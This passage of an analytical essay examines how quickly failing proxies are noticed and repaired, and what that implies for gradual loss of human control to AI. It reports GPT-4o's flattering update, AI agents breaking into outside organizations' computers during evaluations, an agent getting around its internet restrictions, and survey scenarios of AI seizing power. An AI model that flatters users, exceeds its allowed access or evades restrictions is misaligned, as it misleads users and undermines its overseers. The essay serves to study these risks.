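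Even a perfect trial of individuals wouldn't show how fast a profession loses competence, because that depends on whether AI affects only newcomers or experienced people too. Suppose AI prevents newcomers from learning but leaves everyone else's skills intact, careers last forty years, and equal numbers of people join and retire each year. After ten years, a quarter of the profession would have trained with AI, and experienced colleagues could still teach them. If AI also makes experienced people forget their skills, the loss could be much faster. The randomized trials can't narrow Park and colleagues' wide range of estimates for how fast skills fade, because none of them followed established experts who handed their daily work over to AI.

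The participants were also strangers in an online session, so no employer could respond if their skills declined. A hospital that noticed its doctors getting worse could make them do some examinations without AI, or it could decide that their skill no longer mattered and cut their training. Either choice would change the length of the decline by years.

The longest study, and the one that comes closest to observing an institution, is a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that it followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so the students who took up AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

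Homework scores, a proxy for learning, improved while learning apparently got worse. The schools could see this within two and a half years because they already had a second measurement that AI couldn't help with. Airline pilots have a similar test in their regular simulator checks, but many other professionals never sit a closed-book exam after they qualify.

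## What deployed AI systems show about speed

The experiments included nobody who could complain about a failing proxy or decide to change it. When a company offers an AI system to the public, people can do both. Facebook changed what its News Feed rewarded in January 2018 and was still testing corrections in August 2021. OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025 and began withdrawing the update four days later.

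### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than they used to. Rachel Metz of CNN Business, who saw internal documents, reported that the company created a metric that December called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). On 11 January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that his product teams would shift their focus from relevant content to helping people interact with each other (Fortune, 2018). He said that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and he expected them to spend less time on the site.

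Facebook used points to measure progress toward the new goal. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers for how the people were connected. The News Feed favored posts likely to collect points, and the weights did not distinguish kind comments from furious ones.

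In 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like. Some employees suspected a flaw early, and one warned that the weighting could fill people's feeds with controversial posts, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

Within eight months of the announcement, Facebook had evidence of both success and failure. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But many users said in surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse. In the fall, Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

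Repair took much longer. In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting posts that reach people through long chains of reshares. The same month, two of the company's researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had raised its share of negative posts from 50% to 80% and blamed the new algorithm. Facebook made a partial fix in spring 2020 by reducing the boost it gave health and civic posts that people further down the chain were likely to share or comment on. When employees proposed extending this fix, Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but didn't want to launch it if it lowered MSI much. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to expected comments and shares on political posts.

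Facebook also cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, probably by September 2020. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, reactions earned between zero and two points at that time. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that after the change users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. This fix involved no trade-off between engagement and harm, and Facebook could have found that out years earlier by trying it.

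How much harm the algorithm did is less certain. BuzzFeed had a financial interest in complaining, and Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that rise began with the clashes over Catalan independence in fall 2017, before the new algorithm. Regardless of how much harm the algorithm did, Facebook's own researchers believed there was a problem, and the company still took years to act.

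### An update that ChatGPT's users liked

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

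Most tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reported that by then users were widely complaining that ChatGPT supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

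These few days cover only the time after release. OpenAI doesn't say when it began training on the thumbs data, and its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o "for a while". The rollback also restored an older model, trained on an older mix of signals, and didn't give OpenAI a better measure of what is good for users. The company's plan to test future models for flattery is closer to what Christiano means by improving a proxy, and it takes longer than a few days.

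### Why one repair took days and the other took years

| Event | Facebook's News Feed | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Change reaches users | From January 2018 | 24–25 April 2025 |
| Company sees signs of harm | Summer 2018 | By 27 April 2025 |
| First repair | Spring 2020, for some topics | Night of 27 April 2025 |
| Broader repair | Tests expanding in August 2021 | Rollback, 28–29 April 2025 |
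| Time from change to first repair | Just over two years | About three days |

Facebook saw signs of harm after about half a year but took nearly two more years to make its first fix, so ignorance explains only a small part of the delay.

It mattered whether people outside the company could see the harm. Anybody who used ChatGPT that weekend could notice the flattery in their own conversation and post a screenshot. No single Facebook user could tell that political parties across Europe were posting angrier messages, because detecting that took surveys, internal data or conversations with the parties. Most of the evidence therefore stayed inside the company until journalists obtained its documents in 2021, and Facebook's managers could weigh the problem for years without much outside pressure over this particular formula.

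They also had a strong reason to keep the proxy. Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020 by selling users' attention to advertisers, and engagement was a sign of that business's health. Zuckerberg wanted the wider fix only if it didn't lower MSI much, so he was judging the fix by the measure it was supposed to correct. OpenAI also benefits from pleasing its users, and its test group had liked the update. But the update was only days old, and the public complaints gave the company a commercial reason to remove it.

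OpenAI also had a good version to go back to. Facebook could have restored its old formula just as easily, but comments had been falling under that formula. Some European parties also told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to get more attention under the new formula, and changing the weights back in 2020 wouldn't automatically have reversed those changes.

With only two cases, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most. The flattery also appeared suddenly, which made it easy to notice. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the same flattery had arrived in five smaller steps, users might have become used to each one, and each previous version would have been only slightly better than the next. The test group's approval would then have been a reason to keep every update.

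### Approval in conversations with Claude

Users also tend to approve of some conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They looked for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with Claude's, or lead them to hand over a personal decision. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation usually doesn't reveal what the person went on to believe or do.

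Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which includes Claude confirming a delusion or making something up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together accounted for about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

To see how this changed over time, they also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People discussed sensitive subjects with Claude more often, but that can't explain the whole increase, because the share also rose within those subjects.

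The rise may have other explanations. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. The users who give ratings may have changed. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer ratings may have been about those, leaving a larger share about personal matters. The rise came around the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the release alone to explain it. Sharma and colleagues therefore don't attribute the trend to any one cause. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether particular people came to rely on Claude more over the year.

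The user ratings are more directly relevant to failing proxies. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, even when someone appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval was much lower when someone had acted on Claude's suggestions in a way that didn't fit their values, often because they already regretted it. A developer can learn from a thumbs-down that someone regrets sending a message, but is unlikely to learn about a false belief the person still holds.

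A company that trained only on these ratings could make the problem worse without seeing complaints rise, but developers don't have to train that way. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to choose among Claude's answers to 360 artificial prompts, and this did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

### Doctors who sometimes work without AI

A decline in skill can be just as hard to notice, because people who have AI help may rarely work without it. Four Polish clinics were an exception because, as part of a trial, they used AI on some days and not on others. The AI, which they introduced in late 2021, marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the doctors' work without AI in the three months before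 its introduction and the three months after.

The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. If detection kept falling at that rate, it would halve in about nine months, close to the eight-month half-life Park and colleagues used for this skill in their model.

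There are good reasons not to extrapolate the decline that far. Poland suspended its colon cancer screening program on 1 January 2022, midway through the comparison. This freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the groups. Detection also fell most at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, and chance could explain part of that pattern.

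The examinations with AI leave the same uncertainty. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. AI usually increases detection in trials, so either the doctors had become much less attentive or fewer of the later patients had adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also saw several reasons not to blame AI alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible cause, and its search found no other direct evidence of such a decline in clinicians.

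A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The margin of error allows for a small decline, but not one as large as in Poland. The trainees also did no worse after they stopped using AI, though three of them performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

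Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If relying on AI makes doctors less attentive when it is off, their performance could fall within three months and recover once they work without it. A hospital could then reverse the loss fairly quickly, but only if it noticed and was willing to take the AI away for a while. Neither group of researchers followed doctors through the several years of continuous use that the dependence step would involve.

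### How quickly organizations hand over work

Some organizations have handed over a large part of their work to AI in less than a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months, measuring output by the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted per month. The company bought AI tools without limits on their use.

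The announcement itself changed little. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they first used AI, and the increase grew with experience. The company approached its target only in April 2026, the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none before it set the target.

Review didn't keep up. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, which had also become larger. If reviewers spent the same total time reviewing as before, each one got about half as much attention. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more of the code than human review, and the people who still reviewed changes increasingly approved them without comment.

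It is less clear that the code got worse. Developers undid or fixed changes no more often than before. Automated review may have caught the errors, or problems may take longer than a few months to appear. He et al. also warn that the company was unusually favorable to AI and that developers chose when to adopt it, so other companies may move more slowly.

Other evidence on review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. By the end of the period it covers, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. The clearest fall was among contributors the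 paper calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests people who run many AI agents at once. The share of their pull requests that another person reviewed fell from about half in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to less than 30% later.

AI reviewers don't seem to have solved the problem of keeping up with AI-written code so far. Developers who took part in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI made review faster and better, but that the volume of AI-written code led to shallow or skipped reviews. In the survey, those who used AI to review code had no less difficulty keeping up. This could be because people with the most code to review are the most likely to use AI for it.

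AI companies may be moving even faster. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the underlying ratings, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

The share of all American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. At that rate, it would take almost five more years for half of firms to use AI.

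The Census figure counts firms that use AI, which could include a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot, while Anthropic's figure measures how much of its work one company has delegated. Together they suggest that a few firms can delegate much of their work while most haven't started. That fits Christiano's version of the story set inside an AI lab better than the version with courts, police forces and hospitals. But late adopters may need less time than early ones because they start with better AI, so a firm that first uses AI in 2030 could still hand over most of its work by 2031.

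### Pauses after visible incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their AI systems broke into other organizations' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

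Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI acted faster in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

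These pauses are evidence that competition does not yet prevent AI companies from stopping. Both companies gave up weeks of work while rivals could continue. The disruption was limited, though, because the companies paused parts of their own training and testing, and no hospital or police department had to manage without an AI system it relied on.

The incidents were also unusually hard to ignore. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, and investigators could trace the attack to particular agents on particular days. A proxy that slowly stops serving its purpose may never produce an event like that. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, output doubled, the rate of reverted changes stayed flat, and people gradually stopped commenting on the code they approved. If this was a mistake, a manager would not have had an obvious reason to stop it on any particular day.

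## How long earlier technologies and targets took

The evidence on deployed AI covers only a few years, too short a period to show how long a whole society takes to reorganize around a technology or give up a target that has stopped working. This section therefore uses older cases. American factories needed about forty years to benefit much from electricity, and Congress kept a troubled school-testing law for almost fourteen years.

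### Four decades to electrify the factory

By the late 1980s, companies had spent heavily on computers, with little visible effect on productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity.

Edison introduced central power stations for lighting in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still made up less than 0.5% of the mechanical power capacity in American manufacturing, according to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Their share was roughly 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put it at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital grew more than 5% a year between 1919 and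 1929, and its growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Before that, it had grown less than 1% a year for about thirty years.

The way factories adopted electric motors helps explain the delay. In a factory that ran on steam or water, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its power to the machines. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes three stages of change. Owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor that turned the same shaft. Then they divided the machines into groups, each with a smaller motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

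Most of the benefit came with the third stage, and little of it came from saving energy. Without shafts, owners could arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. They could put up lighter, single-story buildings because the walls no longer had to support heavy equipment overhead, and they could alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption of electricity before the 1920s largely to serviceable steam-powered factories, which owners had little to gain from scrapping. Electricity was also expensive. Its real price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920, as utilities built large power stations and regional networks. They could do this partly because they had largely escaped regulation by individual towns. Then the First World War and new laws cut off mass immigration from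 Europe. By the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than they had been ten years before, and employers became choosier about whom they hired. David and Wright think the productivity surge needed both the new factories and the new labor market, so electrification doesn't fully explain the surge or the delay before it.

Reorganization also made the factories dependent on electricity. While an electric motor was turning the old shaft, the owner could in principle have put the steam engine back. After the owner had removed the shafts and moved into a single-story building, going back would have meant building another factory. Motors that drove individual machines passed the halfway mark in the 1920s. On this reading, American manufacturing became dependent on electricity about forty years after Edison's first stations, but only about twenty-five years after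 motors supplied a twentieth of its power.

David warns against using this history to predict a timetable for computers, because the path depends on what firms and governments decide. His figures can be read as showing that computers spread faster than electric motors or at the same pace. Computers went from about 0.5% to 38% of the services that American business equipment provides in about 18 years, while electric motors needed 25 years for the same rise in their share of factory power. But if we count only the motors that drove machines on the factory floor, their share grew by about 26% a year in the early period, almost exactly the rate for computers. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts compared steam, electricity and information technology. He found that information technology was already contributing a relatively large amount to growth before 1995,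 and he thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected more so soon.

### Adoption lags are shrinking

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a particular country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They infer this lag from the shape of the usage curve, which is steep soon after adoption and flatter later. From the curve for steam and motor merchant ships, they estimate that the United States adopted them in about 1813 and Nigeria in 1959.

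The average lag was 47 years and the median 35. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45 years. *How do new technologies diffuse* extends the method to 31 technologies and gives an average of 41 years.

Newer technologies spread faster. It took about a century for half the countries to adopt steamships and railroads, but less than 15 years for personal computers and the internet. On average, a technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Comin and Hobijn say this trend can't continue indefinitely. If a technology invented in 1980 had a lag of 15 years, the trend would bring the lag to zero for one invented in about 2015. After that, the lag would have to be negative, which is impossible.

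American households show a similar speedup by one measure but not by another. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that the time for a technology to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. This estimate is based on the few technologies that reached 70%. When Epoch AI included the others and measured the time to reach 10%, it found no speedup.

These figures mostly measure how long a technology takes to arrive, which limits their use for the whimper story. A country can adopt computers while most of its courts still run on paper. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that rich and poor countries have become more alike in when they adopt technologies, but less alike in how much they use them. Short lags are therefore evidence that the deployment step can start almost everywhere within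 a few years, but much weaker evidence of when hospitals and ministries will have reorganized so thoroughly that they can't go back.

### The argument that AI will be slow too

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI is in the same category as electricity and the internet. They expect it to bring great changes, but slowly. In slides of the same title, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

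In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they don't rely on AI research hitting a wall. They expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly, because a better model has to pass through several more stages before it changes much:

- Developers have to turn the model into products that people can use.
- Users have to learn what the products are good for and change their habits.
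- Organizations and laws have to change, which often requires many parties to act together.

The last stage is the least predictable. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of failing to modernize is obvious. Better AI doesn't remove such obstacles, and Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improving AI wouldn't either, because the obstacles lie outside the AI system.

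They plan to finish a book on the subject in late 2026. The essay was still central to the debate in May 2026, when Thompson (2026) opened *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* by asking whether AI is normal in their sense.

The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier inventions. There are at least three reasons to think the comparison with electricity overstates the delay.

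AI companies need data centers, but offices that adopt AI mostly need the computers and internet connections they already have. David and Wright's main reason for the slow start, that old plant was too good to scrap, therefore hardly applies to an insurance company or a law firm. It still applies to farms and factories, where AI needs new machines to do physical work.

AI can also help businesses reorganize, which electric motors couldn't do. It can draft procedures, move records between databases and answer employees' questions. David reports that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times as much as buying it, partly because people had to learn how to use it. AI could cut that cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of slow habits also suggests this. Nearly a year after the release of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using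 them. Then ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically, and use rose dramatically without users having to learn anything.

Finally, an industry can change even if its existing firms don't. A new insurer could have AI handle claims from its first day, and customers would move to it if it was cheaper. New firms had the same opportunity with electricity, and electrification still took decades. But power was expensive in 1900, and a new factory had few good examples to copy. Both problems are smaller for a new software company adopting AI in 2026.

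These replies are strongest for private companies that do office work, such as the software company that nearly doubled its output in ten months. They are weaker for the institutions in Christiano's story, because nobody can start a rival police department or court to replace a slow one. A city can hire a new supplier, but the council, the police union and the judges all have some say in what the supplier's system may do. So forty years is probably a poor guide to how soon insurers will depend on AI, and a better one for courts.

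Harm can come before diffusion is complete. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions and the damage done by flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise, and both appeared long before most organizations had reorganized around AI. Slow diffusion delays dependence much more reliably than it delays divergence. It also doesn't show that people will stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for that separately, and they point out that a reader can accept their economics without accepting that argument.

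### School tests

People set bad targets before AI existed, so we can also measure how long they took to notice and change them. American school testing is one of the best-documented cases.

In 1987 John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, reported that every state claimed above-average scores for its elementary students. This was partly because the national averages were out of date and schools were teaching to familiar tests. States later attached consequences to the scores. In 2000, researchers at RAND found that students in Texas had improved much more on the state's own test, which determined how the state rated its schools, than on a national test that carried no penalties.

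Congress nevertheless took the Texan approach as a model. The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required annual reading and math tests in grades 3 to 8, demanded that every student be proficient by 2014, and penalized schools that fell behind. Stronger evidence of gaming soon emerged. In 2003 the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used suspicious patterns of answers from the 1990s to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. States could also raise their results legally by lowering the score that counted as proficient. A federal analysis in 2009 found that 15 states had done so between 2005 and 2007.

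Officials acknowledged the problems with No Child Left Behind in 2011. That July, state investigators in Georgia implicated 178 educators in cheating at 44 Atlanta schools. In September, President Obama complained that teachers had to teach to the test and that states had lowered their standards. He offered states waivers from parts of the law. Congress had been due to revise the law in 2007, but didn't replace it until December 2015.

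The replacement, the Every Student Succeeds Act, kept the annual tests but let states decide what should happen to most schools with low scores. It also required states to judge schools by at least one other measure. Many chose attendance, another proxy, which a school can improve by recording absences differently.

Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob found that No Child Left Behind had raised fourth graders' math scores on the separate national test, but found no similar gain in reading. A target that does some good is harder to give up, and the people who defended this one had evidence that it had helped.

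### Crime figures

New York's police introduced their crime-tracking system, CompStat, in 1994. Within four years, *The New York Times* reported falsified crime figures in New York, Philadelphia and other cities. Philadelphia had to withdraw its numbers from the national statistics.

In New York the next steps took much longer. In 2010 the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman published a survey in which more than a hundred retired senior officers described pressure that led to manipulated crime reports. The same year, the *Village Voice* published recordings that Officer Adrian Schoolcraft had secretly made in a Brooklyn precinct. The police commissioner appointed a committee of former federal prosecutors in January 2011. In 2013 the committee concluded that misclassified reports might have an appreciable effect on some of the city's crime rates. In 2015 the department accused 19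 officers in one Bronx precinct of downgrading crimes.

The department kept CompStat and its crime figures, but by 2018 it was also regularly surveying residents about how safe they felt and whether they trusted the police. Adding a second easily measured target to the first is close to the repair we would expect under the whimper story. The original target, like the school tests, had tracked something real. The criminologist Franklin Zimring checked the police figures against independent records, such as death counts and insurance claims for stolen cars, and found that most of the reported fall in crime had occurred.

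| | School tests | New York crime figures |
|---|---|---|
| Target adopted | 1990s in some states, 2002 nationally | 1994 |
| Early public evidence of gaming | 1987 for older tests, 2000 for Texas | 1998 |
| Official recognition of a wider problem | 2011 | 2013 |
| Reform | 2015 | Survey added by 2018 |
| What happened to the proxy | Kept, with other measures added | Kept, with another measure added |
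| From early evidence to reform | 15 years, counting from Texas | About 20 years |

In 2010 the home secretary, Theresa May, abolished the last national targets for police forces in England and Wales, though some forces and local officials kept their own. In 2014 inspectors estimated that the police were still failing to record 19% of the crimes reported to them. Officers had got used to leaving crimes out, and removing the national target didn't change that by itself. Later inspections found that forces missed fewer than one in ten.

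### Which of the delays AI could shorten

In all these cases people could understand the system and had the power to change it. Researchers could compare two sets of test scores, prosecutors could reread a crime report, and Congress could repeal its own law. Nobody lost control of schools or the police because of a bad target. We can use these cases to estimate how long divergence and repair take, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how long the last step of the whimper story would take. They probably also make repair look easier than it would be in that story, because outsiders had measurements that the people under pressure couldn't alter.

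These earlier cases may make divergence look slower than it would be with AI. Teachers had to discover for themselves which kinds of question kept coming up on tests, and a principal who wanted to cheat had to find colleagues willing to help. An AI system trained in simulation could find the same shortcuts in days, and if it already served every school in a state, its next update could spread those shortcuts to all of them.

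A lack of analysis caused little of the delay in repair. Jacob and Levitt's method needed only students' answers and scores, and AI could run something like it after every exam, which might have exposed Atlanta's cheating years earlier. Other evidence is available only once children have grown up, and AI can't shorten that wait.

The clearest delay came from lawmaking. Congress revised No Child Left Behind eight years after the date it had set for itself. AI could have drafted a new bill in an afternoon, but that wouldn't have settled the parties' disagreement over how much the federal government should control schools. A crisis can make legislators move faster, but a proxy that fails slowly seldom causes one.

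Of the delays in electrification, AI most easily avoids the replacement of old plant, at least in office work. It can also shorten the learning, although a manager may need to see a new system get through a bad year before trusting it. AI does least to shorten the delay that occurs when people know about a problem but have reasons to leave it alone. New York's police department was already auditing its own crime reports before the prosecutors' committee arrived. An AI system could have checked every report overnight in 1998, but somebody in the department would still have had to publish the result, and the commanders' careers depended on the figures staying low.

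## What surveys and forecasts imply about the time available

A reform that takes fifteen years won't help if society has only five. To estimate how much time we have, researchers have surveyed each other on which AI catastrophe is most likely, when machines will match people, and how soon after that machines will far surpass people. Nobody appears to have surveyed them on how long the "going out with a whimper" story would take.

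### Which catastrophe, but not how long

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) came closest in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which asked about the whimper story by name. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 AI safety or governance researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause.

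The survey described the whimper story as AI systems pursuing "easy-to-measure goals" instead of what people care about, so that humanity permanently loses "some influence over the future". The other four named scenarios were a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, the influence-seeking systems of Christiano's Part II, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other scenarios".

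Respondents disagreed strongly despite the near-tie. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random.

The wording also makes the whimper story look less likely than the gradual process it describes, because respondents had to exclude any case in which Part II or the single hostile system also occurred. If people lost control of society over ten years and AI systems then seized power in a week, the case counted as Part II. The survey therefore measured the chance of a whimper that doesn't end in a bang, and Christiano thought a bang was quite possible. The only word about speed in the five scenario descriptions was "quickly", which described the single hostile system.

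Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* also reported unpublished results from the survey, in which the median respondent saw about a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe overall and about 5% within fifty years. Neither figure helps show how long the loss of control would take, since a catastrophe in 2065 could follow forty years of erosion or one bad year. All the respondents had also chosen to work on AI risk. Clarke and colleagues called their results "signposts", which seems about right given that there were only 75 respondents and they had low confidence in their answers.

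### From human-level AI to far beyond it

In its surveys, AI Impacts has asked a much larger group, researchers who have published at the main AI conferences, a question closer to one about duration. It asks them to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to give the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point, and within thirty. "Vastly better" can mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.

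In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median answers gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 60% chance that it would within thirty. The typical respondent therefore expected the transition to take decades. The answers have been fairly stable. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts expected superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level AI.

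But the interval in this question begins only when machines can do every task better than people, and a society could already depend on weaker machines by then. The question also concerns what machines can do, not whether courts or hospitals use them. A long interval after human-level AI would give people more time only if they still had some control when it began.

Respondents may also not have thought hard about intervals. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it's hard to see what could fill the 69 years in between. Since the 2022 survey, the first date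 had moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, does estimate the length of takeoff directly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses three milestones that matter here:

- **Automated coder.** AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** AI can do all the research as well, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
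- **Superintelligence.** AI beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional.

In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three, leaving a 40% chance that it would take longer.

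The group's dates have moved a lot since. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave medians for the automated coder of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland). A commenter on the update read a chart as giving even odds by July 2029 of AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. That must be Kokotajlo's forecast, because it is earlier than Lifland's median for even the automated coder. Kokotajlo's medians for the two milestones are therefore about a year apart, though his median estimate of the gap between them could be different.

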